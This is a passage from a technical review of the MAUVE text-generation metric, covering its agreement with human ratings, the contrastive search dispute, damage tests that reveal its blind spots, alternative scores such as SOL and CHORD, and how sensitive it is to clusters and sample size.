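The readers' ranking is uncertain too. A rough calculation that treats all the ratings as independent gives a standard error of about 10 points for the gap between any two settings. The gaps in the two disputed pairs are 12.4 and 8.8 points, so both disagreements with MAUVE may be due to chance. Some of the agreement could also be due to chance. For example, XL and Large with top-p are only 3 points apart.

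Readers found the task hard. By the fitted scores, they would pick human text over the best machine setting 58% of the time, and over the worst only 69% of the time. The worst setting was ancestral sampling from GPT-2 Medium, whose perplexity was about ten times the human value. If readers often missed faults that large, their ratings can provide only a rough check on a score.

All eight settings used models from one family, now far out of date, and people rated only web text. For news and stories, Pillutla and colleagues checked MAUVE against trained classifiers instead of people. MAUVE tended to be lower when a classifier could more easily tell machine text from human text, with correlations of 0.956 for news and 0.893 for stories in 2021.

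Two recent papers compare newly computed scores with the 2021 ratings. In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) propose a score that represents each text by the vectors of all its tokens instead of a single vector. It correlated slightly better with the readers' ratings than MAUVE did. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found correlations between −0.21 and 0 for MAUVE with its usual GPT-2 embeddings, and between 0.79 and 0.93 with ELECTRA embeddings. They attribute the difference to the length of the text window. Whatever the cause, the figure of 0.952 depends on how MAUVE is computed as well as on the texts.

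### Contrastive search against contrastive decoding

The best-known disagreement between MAUVE and readers concerns two decoding methods from 2022. Both try to avoid loops without drawing tokens at random.

Contrastive search looks at the *k* most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 10. It gives each one a score that rewards probability and penalises similarity to the text so far, then takes the token with the highest score:

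$$(1-\alpha)\,p(v\mid x)-\alpha\max_j\, s(h_v,h_{x_j})$$

Here *v* is a candidate token, *x* is the text so far, and *s* is the cosine similarity between the model's internal vector for the candidate and its vector for an earlier token. The weight α is typically 0.6.

Contrastive decoding uses two models, a large "expert" and a small "amateur". It discards tokens that the expert considers less than a tenth as likely as its top choice, which is the same rule as min-p at 0.1. From the rest, it takes the token with the highest value of

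$$\log p_{\text{expert}}(v\mid x)-\log p_{\text{amateur}}(v\mid x)$$

The idea is that small models are especially prone to repetition and bland phrasing, so subtracting the amateur's scores from the expert's removes some of those faults from the output.

Suppose a story keeps repeating "the door opened", and the model has just written "the door" again. The invented numbers below show how both methods stop the repetition.

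| Next token | Probability (expert) | Probability (amateur) | Similarity to earlier text | Contrastive search score | Contrastive decoding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opened | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| creaked | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 1.61 |

Greedy decoding would choose "opened". Contrastive search chooses "creaked" because "opened" is too similar to the preceding text, and contrastive decoding chooses "creaked" because the amateur model gives it a much lower probability than the expert model does.

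In *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, Su and Xu ran both methods on GPT-2 XL, with prompts from news articles, Wikipedia and stories. Four native English speakers then compared the two continuations of 150 prompts, without knowing which method had produced which. They chose the one more likely to have been written by a human, considering coherence, fluency and informativeness.

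| Kind of text | MAUVE, contrastive search | MAUVE, contrastive decoding | Readers chose contrastive search | Readers chose contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.841 | 0.922 | 68.5% | 29.5% |
| Wikipedia | 0.780 | 0.915 | 65.0% | 33.0% |
| Stories | 0.847 | 0.932 | 67.0% | 32.0% |

MAUVE was higher for contrastive decoding than for contrastive search on all three kinds of text, but readers chose contrastive search about twice as often. Su and Xu concluded that MAUVE "does not accurately reflect human preferences".

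The same paper also reprints human comparisons from *Contrastive Decoding* that support MAUVE. Readers preferred contrastive decoding to both top-p sampling and typical sampling on all three kinds of text. Contrastive decoding also had the higher MAUVE score in all six comparisons, while the failures all involve contrastive search.

Part of the gap may arise because MAUVE scored less text than the human readers saw. Su and Xu computed MAUVE on the first 128 tokens of each continuation, but the texts were up to 256 tokens long. They print a Wikipedia continuation generated by contrastive decoding that starts sensibly and later collapses into a long run of the word "company". Collapses that begin after token 128 would put readers off without affecting MAUVE. Pillutla and colleagues have since recommended using texts of at least 256 tokens, and preferably 512.

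### The reply from MAUVE's authors

In 2023, Pillutla and colleagues replied that MAUVE should give contrastive search a low score. They accept that contrastive search produces good text, which means its Type I error is small, but argue that its Type II error is probably large. Contrastive search always picks the next token from a handful of likely ones, so it can miss the occasional surprising words that people use. They recommend MAUVE only when the aim is to match both the quality and the diversity of human text.

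Su and Xu's own figures support the claim that contrastive search avoids surprises. Their coherence scores for it are equivalent to perplexities of 4.0 for news, 4.8 for Wikipedia and 5.0 for stories. In *Decoding Decoded*, which used the same three kinds of text, human continuations averaged 15.5 and contrastive decoding scored between 8 and 9. Contrastive search did have higher n-gram diversity than contrastive decoding, but that score is computed for each text separately, so it cannot measure whether a whole collection covers the range of what people write.

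The reply explains less well why contrastive search scored lower than contrastive decoding. Pillutla and colleagues stress that contrastive search picks each token deterministically, but so does contrastive decoding. Each method generated only one continuation per prompt, so the MAUVE scores could not reflect that a second run would produce the same text. The gap more likely comes from how far down the ranking of probable tokens each method can choose. Contrastive search had only five or six candidates at every step, while contrastive decoding has more when the expert model's distribution is flat. Pillutla and colleagues did not support their explanation by measuring the two errors separately for contrastive search.

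The difference between quality and human-likeness does not explain Su and Xu's result on its own, because they asked readers which text was more likely to be written by a human. MAUVE had reached 0.952 on that same question.

MAUVE and human readers also disagree because readers see only a few texts at once. A reader who compares two continuations can notice that one is repetitive or makes no sense, but not that a system never writes certain kinds of text. The two invented systems in the previous section have the same MAUVE, but readers shown single texts would often reject those from the looping system and find nothing wrong with those from the over-truncated system, which never writes poems.

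This supports MAUVE in the contrastive search dispute, but it also weakens the 2021 validation, which used the same kind of pairwise comparison. If readers cannot see Type II errors, their ratings can only confirm that MAUVE responds to Type I errors. MAUVE correlated strongly with reader ratings partly because the two types of error did not trade off against each other across the eight GPT-2 settings, but they apparently did with contrastive search.

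Validating both parts of the score would require showing readers whole sets of texts or measuring coverage in some other way. An earlier method, HUSE, combines human ratings for Type I errors with the model's probabilities for Type II errors. But Pillutla and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to apply HUSE to truncated sampling, which gives some human text a probability of zero.

Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on what the texts are for. Some researchers use language models to write synthetic texts in place of private documents they cannot share. Such a collection should contain unusual documents in the right proportions, so a method that leaves them out deserves a lower score. But if someone wants one good ending for a story, it doesn't matter that the system could never have written certain other endings. Choosing contrastive decoding for its MAUVE score would have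 given that person the text that readers liked less.

In *Adaptive Contrastive Search*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and colleagues (2024) found a similar conflict, again with GPT-2 XL. They varied *k* and α at each step according to how uncertain the model was, and included a more extreme version, DoubleExp, to show that MAUVE and readers can disagree. DoubleExp had a higher MAUVE than ordinary contrastive search on news (0.907 against 0.875), Wikipedia (0.841 against 0.780) and stories (0.857 against 0.850). Five native speakers compared 240 pairs of texts, and rated ordinary contrastive search more coherent in 48% of pairs and DoubleExp in 16%. They rated ordinary contrastive search more fluent in 28% and DoubleExp in 10%. In the other pairs they saw little difference.

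The researchers chose DoubleExp to illustrate the problem, so their result shows that such conflicts exist but not how common they are. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues more generally against tuning models to imitate observed human behaviour, but it uses the same pair of methods and so does not add a new test case.

### Resembling human text and being good

With GPT-2, more human-like text was usually better, because the main ways it differed from human writing were loops and gibberish. Even then, the link was weaker at the top of the ranking. By the 2021 ratings, readers would choose human text over GPT-2 XL with top-p 58% of the time when asked which was more likely to be by a human, but only 51% of the time when asked which was more interesting.

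Studies of newer models suggest that the gap between human-likeness and reader preference has grown. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with answers that people had posted on an online platform. They judged the direct AI answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. The annotators answered both questions on the same screen, so one answer may have influenced the other. Even so, an evaluation that rewards only resemblance to human text probably could not have predicted their preferences.

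However, a text can resemble human writing and still be preferred. The same study included a method called OMRA, whose answers seemed more human than the human-written ones in 31.1% of comparisons, far more often than the direct answers did. Annotators preferred OMRA's answers to the human-written ones in 67.4% of comparisons, the highest share for any method. This is only suggestive, because the confidence intervals for OMRA and one of the other methods overlap, but it fits the idea that making AI text more human-like can improve it, even though the human-written answers were not the favourite.

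*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that annotators in several languages tended to prefer human text when they recognised it and machine text when they could not. One Russian annotator identified the source of every news text correctly and favoured the human ones, while two others, who were right less often, favoured the machine ones. The pattern is tentative because some languages had only two or three annotators, but it suggests that asking people which text they prefer partly measures how they feel about AI, as well as how good the text is.

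*HumT DumT* (2025) scored how human-like the tone of replies was in datasets where people had chosen between two replies from a language model. The preferred replies were about 4% less human-like on average. This held in every topic, including creative writing, except for greetings, where the preferred replies were 3% more human-like. The difference is small, and people choose replies for many other reasons, such as accuracy and clarity.

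These three studies measure which answers, news texts and chat replies people prefer. They do not test how well MAUVE predicts those preferences, and tone is only one part of what MAUVE's embeddings capture. Even so, they undermine the assumption behind using MAUVE as a quality score, which is that text closer to human writing is better. MAUVE falls when a system's output moves away from the reference corpus, whether the text gets worse, as with GPT-2's loops, or better.

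The reference corpus can contain writing that readers dislike. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, one annotator disliked both the human and the machine answer in 22% of cases. Feedback suggested this was partly because some human answers from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, were mean-spirited. A system that matched the tone and frequency of those answers would get a higher MAUVE score against a Zhihu corpus than one that left them out.

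## Which faults in a text does MAUVE miss?

Readers' ratings can show whether MAUVE ranks whole systems sensibly, but not which faults lower the score. To find out, several groups have damaged human writing in known ways. They split a collection of human texts in half and score one half against the other, which serves as the reference corpus. This baseline score is close to 1 because people wrote both halves. The researchers then damage the scored half, for example by deleting every "the", and compute the score again. If it hardly falls, MAUVE misses that fault.

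The two halves have to contain different texts. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* that a corpus compared with itself gets a perfect score, so any damage could only lower that score and every metric would pass.

A drop in the MAUVE score does not necessarily mean that the text has become worse, because harmless rewording can also lower the score. Of the studies in this section, only the one by Liu and colleagues measures how large this effect is.

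### What clustering discards

MAUVE replaces each text with the number of its cluster, so differences between texts in the same cluster cannot affect the score. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, write this as an identity. If *P*(*c*) is the share of human texts in cluster *c*, and *P*(·|*c*) is the distribution of human texts inside that cluster, then

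$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\underbrace{\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}}_{\text{between clusters}}+\underbrace{\sum_c P(c)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot|c)\,\|\,Q(\cdot|c)\big)}_{\text{within clusters}}$$

The same identity holds with MAUVE's mixture *R* in place of *Q*. MAUVE computes only the first term. The second is never negative, so clustering can make two distributions look more alike than they are, but never less alike. For example, a system might write news reports, stories and poems in exactly the human proportions, but contradict itself halfway through every text. If these texts still land in the same clusters as ordinary texts of the same kind, the system gets a perfect MAUVE score.

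Pimentel and colleagues tested which kinds of damage move texts to other clusters. They used 2,500 human web articles as the reference corpus and altered another 2,500 in five ways. For comparison, they scored 2,500 texts by GPT-2 XL.

- Removing every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect. The articles still came out closer to human writing than GPT-2 XL's texts did.
- Cutting each text to a third of its length had a larger effect than removing the articles.
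- Exchanging the first halves of texts across the corpus, so that most began on one subject and ended on another, clearly increased the distance.
- Removing all common function words, such as "that" and "so", made the corpus look utterly different from the reference.
- Shuffling all the words in each text had a similarly large effect.

Repeating the comparison with other divergences in place of MAUVE's area under the curve gave the same ranking of the alterations each time. The choice of divergence therefore does not explain why MAUVE overlooks missing articles.

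Pimentel and colleagues suggest that insensitivity to such surface faults may be an advantage. Good language models rarely make grammatical mistakes, so a score that is insensitive to grammar can better reflect more important differences. But Pimentel and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this to game the score, and they consider it undesirable that length affects the score more than missing articles do.

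In the same study, clusters built from web text could predict whether a restaurant or shop review was positive, as long as there were enough clusters. They could not reliably predict which of 46 journalists had written an article, or which of 20 discussion groups a post came from. Clusters built from the articles or posts themselves did much better. K-means divides texts according to the largest differences in the collection it is given, so the faults MAUVE can detect depend partly on the texts being compared.

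### Does the clustering or the embedding do the work?

Pimentel and colleagues also asked why MAUVE agreed so well with the 2021 reader ratings. They calculated MAUVE's divergence and several older ones both from clusters and from simple models that predict each word from the previous four. Every divergence agreed better with readers when calculated from clusters, and two of the older ones did slightly better than MAUVE's. They concluded that MAUVE "was right for the wrong reasons", because its success came from the clusters, not the new divergence.

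This comparison changed two things at once. The cluster version used an embedding model and sorted the vectors into groups, while the word-prediction version did neither. In 2023, Pillutla and colleagues separated the two by keeping the embeddings and replacing the clustering with other methods, such as comparing each text with its nearest neighbours or training a classifier to tell human vectors from machine ones. With suitable settings, these versions had correlations of 0.95 to 1.0 with standard MAUVE.

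Then they changed the embeddings. One version averaged the GloVe vectors of all the words in a text. GloVe, a method from 2014, gives each word a fixed vector whatever its context. Two other versions used no learned vectors and instead measured how many short token sequences two texts share, either as unbroken runs or with gaps allowed. The table shows the correlation with the 2021 ratings under the strict rule from the previous section, which allows for noise in the scores.

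| Representation of each text | Human-like | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 embedding (standard) | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.762 |
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 0.928 | 0.738 | 0.833 |
| Shared runs of tokens | 0.500 | 0.262 | 0.429 |
| Shared sequences with gaps | 0.286 | 0.214 | 0.214 |

Pillutla and colleagues conclude that MAUVE works because of the embedding, not the clustering. The evidence supports this, but to save time they computed the two versions without learned vectors from only 800 and 200 texts, so some of those versions' weakness may be noise.

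The GloVe result also shows that agreement with reader ratings doesn't prove a score can detect scrambled word order. An average of word vectors doesn't depend on word order, so this version of MAUVE cannot distinguish a text from the same words shuffled. Pillutla and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling the words, which did lower the standard score. Yet the GloVe version agreed with readers at least as well as the standard one. None of the eight GPT-2 settings produced sensible words in scrambled order, so the ratings cannot show whether a score detects that fault.

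Embedding models can also agree on ordinary machine text. MAUVE scores computed with GPT-2 embeddings and with embeddings from RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, had a correlation of 0.962 across GPT-2 settings. Pillutla and colleagues also tested for bias when the same model generates and embeds the text. They compared news articles by GPT-2 and Grover, and Grover's were closer to human news with either model's embeddings. Generation perplexity does seem to have this bias. When Kornhardt and colleagues scored texts with GPT-2 Large, that model's own texts got a perplexity of 7.5, better than the 8.5 of the larger GPT-2 XL.

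### Damage at the start of a text

MAUVE can give similar results with two embedding models on ordinary text but completely different results on damaged text. He and colleagues took 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of around 256 tokens and used 1,000 as the reference corpus. In each of the other 1,000, they damaged ten consecutive tokens at the very start, in the middle or at the very end, either by replacing them with random tokens from the vocabulary or by shuffling them. They computed MAUVE with embeddings from GPT-2 Large, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, a model trained to spot words that another model has substituted.

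| Damage to ten tokens | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.966 |
| Random tokens at the start | 0.949 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Random tokens in the middle | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Random tokens at the end | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Shuffled at the start | 0.916 | 0.342 | 0.044 |
| Shuffled in the middle | 0.943 | 0.603 | 0.164 |
| Shuffled at the end | 0.020 | 0.242 | 0.041 |

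With GPT-2 embeddings, putting random tokens at the start of the texts lowered the MAUVE score by 1.3%, which is within the variation between runs. Putting them at the end lowered the score to 0.004, almost the lowest possible value.

The cause is the way MAUVE uses GPT-2, keeping only the vector that the model computes at the last token. GPT-2 reads from left to right and uses the vector at each token to predict the next one, which usually depends most on the most recent words. In GPT-2 Large, He and colleagues found that each token draws mostly on nearby earlier tokens. RoBERTa reads in both directions and gives weight to particular tokens wherever they occur.

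A long generated text that begins with nonsense and then recovers can get nearly the same score as one that is sensible throughout, while one that turns to nonsense only in its last sentence is heavily penalised.

MAUVE has the opposite weakness with RoBERTa and ELECTRA embeddings. Ten random tokens, about 4% of a paragraph, reduce the ELECTRA score to 0.03 or less. Pure gibberish could hardly score lower, so the ELECTRA version can detect a fault but not measure how severe it is.

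### Sentence order and missing endings

He and colleagues applied 17 other kinds of damage to the Wikipedia paragraphs, including dropped words, wrong verb forms and negated sentences. A version of MAUVE passed a test if its score fell steadily as the damage increased. The GPT-2 version failed two tests, the RoBERTa version one and the ELECTRA version none.

Only the GPT-2 version of MAUVE failed the truncation test, which cut off the ends of the paragraphs. Its score dropped at the first cut and then stayed about the same as more text was removed.

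The GPT-2 and RoBERTa versions of MAUVE did not respond properly when He et al. swapped pairs of sentences. The researchers left the last sentence in place because they already knew that the GPT-2 version reacts to changes there. Both scores dropped sharply, however, when the researchers swapped units smaller than sentences. Only the ELECTRA version responded properly to reordered sentences, perhaps because ELECTRA's training made it sensitive to errors in a text. It also reacted more strongly than other scores to missing articles and prepositions, so it may exaggerate minor faults.

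ELECTRA also agreed best with the 2021 reader ratings, with a correlation of 0.976 for human-likeness, against 0.952 for GPT-2 and 0.929 for RoBERTa. With only eight settings, these gaps are too small to mean much, so the damage tests are better evidence for choosing ELECTRA.

He and colleagues found faults that perplexity misses as well. They built nonsense texts by stringing together common four-token phrases at random, such as "in the middle of" followed by "the top of the". GPT-2 Large gave human Wikipedia text a perplexity of 25.6, but nonsense built from the ten most common phrases scored 4.5 and nonsense built from the hundred most common scored 18.2. The first few tokens of a phrase make the next one easy to predict, and the mismatch between phrases barely affects the model's predictions. Seq-rep-4, the share of repeated 4-grams, did expose the fault, with a value of 0.019 for human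 text and 0.539 for the ten-phrase nonsense.

### Averaging the vectors, and SOL

Kornhardt and colleagues reproduced the problem with early damage and found that averaging the vectors of all the tokens, instead of keeping the last one, makes MAUVE respond, but too abruptly. They inserted a meaningless marker token into texts at increasing rates. With averaged vectors, the score was already close to zero when the marker made up 10% of the text, so it could no longer distinguish moderate from severe damage. Once human and damaged texts share no clusters, MAUVE cannot fall any further, even if the vectors move further apart.

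Averaging the token vectors also loses information. If each token had a single number instead of a vector, a text with the values 0 and 2 would have the same average as a text with the values 1 and 1, although the two share no values.

SOL, the score that Kornhardt and colleagues propose instead, avoids this loss and uses no clusters. The name is short for sliced optimal transport for language, and the score works as follows:

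1. A language model turns each text into a cloud of points, one for each token.
2. SOL picks a random direction and measures how far each point lies along it. This turns the text into a list of numbers, which SOL sorts.
3. It combines the sorted numbers into one number, using a second set of random weights. Every text in a collection gets one number in this way.
4. It sorts the numbers for the human texts and the numbers for the machine texts, and averages the squared gaps between numbers at the same position in the two lists.
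5. It repeats this with many random directions and combines the results.

A lower SOL means a closer match. Kornhardt and colleagues prove that SOL is zero only when the two distributions are identical, if the language model never gives two different texts the same vectors. In their test, SOL rose when random tokens replaced the beginning of a text, but MAUVE did not change.

### Incoherent text and CHORD

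A passage can be fluent in every sentence and still make no sense as a whole. Liu and colleagues built a score for this fault, called CHORD. It puts each text into a sentence that asks a language model what the text, "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas, means in one word". The model, by default the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, does not write an answer. CHORD takes the vector from the end of the prompt, three layers from the top of the model, and compares the human and machine vectors by

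$$\text{CHORD}=\overline{k(g,g')}+\overline{k(r,r')}-2\,\overline{k(g,r)},\qquad k(a,b)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *g* and *g′* are vectors of machine texts, *r* and *r′* are vectors of human texts, and each bar is an average over all pairs. The function *k* is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and σ is the typical distance between two human texts. If machine texts resemble human texts as much as texts within each group resemble each other, the terms cancel and CHORD is near zero.

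To test the score, Liu and colleagues damaged 500 passages from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit in nine ways. They also had a language model paraphrase sentences in the same passages. For MAUVE, they used a different summary of the same curve, because the usual score stops falling when the damage is large. The figures below show how many standard deviations each result lies above the typical distance between two sets of human texts. A score detects a fault only if the figure is clearly higher than the one for harmless paraphrase in the same column.

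| Change, at its most severe | MAUVE, GPT-2 | MAUVE, ELECTRA | Generation perplexity | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 27.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 23.1 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 25.6 |
| Contradiction | 27.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 84.3 |
| Sentence that does not follow | 21.0 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 331 |
| Drift to another topic | 18.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 79.7 |
| Sentences reordered | 24.5 | 13.7 | 7.4 | 358 |
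| Words shuffled within sentences | 1.1 | 72.5 | 46.9 | 740 |
| Sentences duplicated | 56.5 | 89.7 | 62.4 | 857 |
| Sentences from diffusion models | 35.8 | 81.2 | 62.4 | 1,150 |
| Sentences from other documents | 44.9 | 76.2 | 35.9 | 1,082 |

With GPT-2 embeddings, MAUVE scores changed as much with harmless paraphrase as with contradictions. MAUVE clearly detected only duplicated sentences and the two kinds of mixing. In tests by He and colleagues, MAUVE passed when they negated sentences, but they had no harmless edits for comparison, so the score may have fallen because the wording changed rather than the meaning.

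ELECTRA embeddings also detected reordered sentences and shuffled words, but barely distinguished contradictions and reversed causes from paraphrases. Liu and colleagues tried three newer embedding models too, and none detected reversed causes.

The figure of 1.1 for shuffled words seems to conflict with Pimentel and colleagues, who found that shuffling a text had a large effect with GPT-2 embeddings. The last token may explain both this conflict and the high figure for harmless edits, but nobody has tested that explanation. Shuffling a whole text usually replaces the final full stop with an ordinary word, whereas shuffling within sentences can leave the full stop in place. The paraphrases may also have changed how passages end.

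Liu and colleagues then swapped the embeddings of the two scores. GPT-2 embeddings with CHORD's distance formula detected three of the nine faults, while Qwen embeddings with MAUVE's clustering detected all nine. This supports Pillutla and colleagues' view that the embedding matters most. The formula mainly affected how many texts the comparison needed.

The coherence prompt helped only with a capable model. With GPT-2 Large, averaging the token vectors detected 24 of 40 combinations of fault and severity, despite the saturation problem that Kornhardt and colleagues describe, while using the last token detected 8. For 17 of the 40, the last-token version reacted more strongly to paraphrase than to the damage.

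### CHORD against human judgement, and its limits

Liu and colleagues also scored real generators, using ten sets of 500 texts from each. Two small diffusion models, SEDD and MDLM, had MAUVE scores of 0.89 and 0.87, higher than GPT-2 Medium at 0.81 and GPT-2 Large at 0.77. CHORD scores put both GPT-2 models much closer to human text than any of the diffusion models, whose outputs changed topic and repeated themselves more often. Blind human evaluation supported CHORD's ranking. In a separate test with 128-token continuations, high-temperature text scored higher on MAUVE than fresh human text, so the metric can mislead anyone who uses it to choose a temperature.

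On the 2021 ratings of GPT-2 text, CHORD had a correlation of 0.98 for both human-likeness and sense. In each case, it ranked the eight settings in the same order as readers did, except for one swapped pair of neighbours. For interest, its correlation was 0.86, slightly below the 0.90 of a simpler score that uses a small sentence-embedding model.

The damage tests favour CHORD to some extent, because Liu and colleagues designed both the score and the faults around coherence. The faults are also artificial, and one example of a reversed cause only changes "opt out" to "opt in". A language model related to the one inside CHORD wrote some of the damaged sentences, but the results held when Liu and colleagues used a model from another company instead.

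A simpler method may also work. When Liu and colleagues asked the same Qwen model to rate each passage for coherence from 0 to 10, the ratings detected all nine faults. The signals were weaker than CHORD's (16.2 against 84.3 for contradictions), but paraphrasing produced a signal of only 0.3.

CHORD scores depend on the language model, the prompt and the reference corpus, so they are comparable only when all three stay the same. The full version needs about 54 gigabytes of graphics memory, though two smaller versions also detected all nine faults. Liu and colleagues stress that CHORD does not measure factual accuracy, usefulness or what readers prefer.

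### A test with a known true distribution

Damage tests start from human writing, whose true probabilities nobody knows. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*, avoid this problem by inventing a language with known probabilities. Using a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, they counted how often one token follows another in a collection of web text. They used those frequencies as the probabilities of the invented language, so each token depends only on the one before it.

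They then tested the samplers of diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked text and fill in many tokens at each step. Normally a neural network estimates the probabilities for each gap, but the researchers supplied the exact ones, so any remaining error came from the sampler. The sampler makes errors because it fills several gaps at once as if they were independent. If two neighbouring gaps could be "New York" or "Los Angeles", it may write "New Angeles".

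With few steps, the generated text broke the language's rules badly. For most samplers the error disappeared only when the number of steps approached the length of the text, 1,024 tokens. The common scores often did not reveal this:

- One sampler, LLaDA's, produced text that was highly probable under the true rules at few steps, even though its token pairs occurred in the wrong proportions and its variety had collapsed.
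- Sharpening the probabilities, which is what a low temperature does, improved generation perplexity while moving the text away from the true distribution.
- MAUVE could stay high even when many token pairs occurred in the wrong proportions.

Each token in the invented language depends only on neighbouring tokens, so the texts read as nonsense. GPT-2 Large, which supplied the embeddings, was trained on ordinary prose and may be poor at distinguishing one kind of nonsense from another. The result shows that a high MAUVE score does not guarantee a correct sampler, but the problem may be larger or smaller for real text.

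### Factual errors and sameness

No study here properly tests whether MAUVE detects factual errors. He et al. swapped names within a paragraph, so that a person who went to an office in Boston and talked about Paris now went to an office in Paris and talked about Boston. MAUVE's score fell, but without a harmless edit for comparison, the drop does not show that MAUVE detected the false statement. There is little reason to expect it to, because MAUVE has no source of facts to check against, and a news report with the wrong date will usually belong in the same cluster as one with the right date.

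In one of the two forms of sameness, a system writes the same text for different prompts. Kornhardt and colleagues simulated this by replacing a growing share of a collection with copies of a single text. Unigram entropy stayed the same and generation perplexity improved, because both are averages over individual texts, but SOL detected the change.

MAUVE's formula implies that the score should fall too. Suppose human texts are spread evenly over 500 clusters, and a system matches them except that a fifth of its output is copies of one text. All the copies land in one cluster, which then holds about 20% of the machine texts and 0.2% of the human ones. With *c* = 5 and no smoothing, MAUVE is about 0.78.

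In the other form, a system always gives the same answer to the same prompt. As with contrastive search, MAUVE cannot detect this from one text per prompt.

The table summarises the results for MAUVE with three embedding models. "Untested" means that none of these studies tried the combination.

| Fault | GPT-2 (default) | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens at the start or in the middle | Mostly missed | Detected | Detected |
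| Random tokens at the end | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Words shuffled across the whole text | Detected | Untested | Untested |
| Words shuffled within sentences | Missed | Untested | Detected |
| Sentences in the wrong order | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Contradictions and reversed causes | No different from paraphrase | Untested | No different from paraphrase |
| Factual errors | Untested against harmless edits | Untested against harmless edits | Untested against harmless edits |
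| Many copies of one text | Untested; formula implies a fall | Untested; formula implies a fall | Untested; formula implies a fall |
| Same answer to a repeated prompt | Missed with one text per prompt | Missed with one text per prompt | Missed with one text per prompt |

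## How much does a MAUVE score depend on its own settings?

The same texts can get quite different MAUVE scores depending on the method of computation and its settings. A system's score also varies with the number of texts. For these reasons, Pillutla and colleagues recommend using MAUVE only for relative comparisons. Two scores are comparable only if the method, settings and number of texts all match. The table shows which way each setting moves the score.

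| Setting | Usual value | Effect of increasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Texts per side (*n*) | 5,000 | Up if the number of clusters stays fixed; down if it grows with *n* |
| Clusters (*k*) | 500, or a tenth of *n* | Down |
| Scaling constant (*c*) | 5 | Down |
| Smoothing | None in 2021, half a text per cluster in 2023 | Up |
| K-means seed | Random | Small changes in either direction |
| Text length | Up to 1,024 tokens | Down for GPT-2 |
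| Mismatch with the reference corpus | As small as possible | Down |

### Clusters and sample size

Changing the number of clusters can move a MAUVE score across almost its whole range. With a single cluster, every system scores 1 because all human and machine texts fall into the same group. With one cluster per text, no human text shares a cluster with a machine text, so every system gets the lowest possible score. Splitting a cluster can reveal a difference between human and machine texts but never hide one, so more clusters mean lower scores. In 2021, Pillutla and colleagues found that with 5,000 texts, every system scored close to 1 below about 100 clusters and close to 0 above about 2,000. The ranking of systems hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.99 between the default of 500 clusters and other values from 100 to 5,000.

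The number of texts matters because cluster counts are noisy. Suppose people wrote both collections, so that the true score is 1. Each cluster will still contain slightly different numbers of texts from the two collections. If the counts are not too small, the expected divergences are approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)\approx(1-\lambda)^2\,\frac{k}{n},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)\approx\lambda^2\,\frac{k}{n}$$

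Putting these into the MAUVE formula with *c* = 5, 500 clusters and no smoothing gives the score that human writing would get against other human writing:

| Texts per side | Approximate score, human against human |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 |

The approximation is roughest in the first row, because two texts per cluster are too few for it to work well. With the usual one cluster per ten texts, the formula gives 0.97. This agrees with a published result from He and colleagues, who compared two undamaged sets of 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and got scores between 0.961 and 0.969, depending on the embedding model.

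With a fixed number of clusters, a small sample makes the score too low. Pillutla and colleagues warn that small samples make the score too high. Both can be true because their 2021 experiment on sample size set the number of clusters, *k*, to a tenth of the number of texts, *n*. This kept *k*/*n*, and therefore the noise, the same for every sample size. Smaller samples had fewer clusters, which raised the score by hiding more of the difference between human and machine text.

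The advice to use at least 1,000 texts per side also makes most sense with this rule. For 1,000 texts, the rule gives 100 clusters, about the fewest that separated the systems in the 2021 test. With 500 clusters, 1,000 texts would be too few.

### What the error bound says

In 2023, Pillutla and colleagues proved a limit on the average estimation error. It applies to a close relative of MAUVE, the weighted average of the two soft errors over all values of λ, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. Leaving out a constant and a factor of log *n* on the first two terms, the limit is

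$$\text{average error}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}+\frac{k}{n}+\frac{1}{k}$$

The first two terms come from estimating cluster shares from a finite sample. The third comes from replacing texts with clusters, and it assumes the best possible clustering, which k-means may not find.

With *k* = 500 and *n* = 5,000, the terms are 0.32, 0.10 and 0.002. Their sum, 0.42, is too large to serve as a margin of error, because the eight GPT-2 settings in the human evaluation had values between 0.010 and 0.042 on this measure. Actual errors are much smaller than the bound, partly because the bound has to cover the worst case. For example, the sampling error is much lower if a few clusters hold most of the texts.

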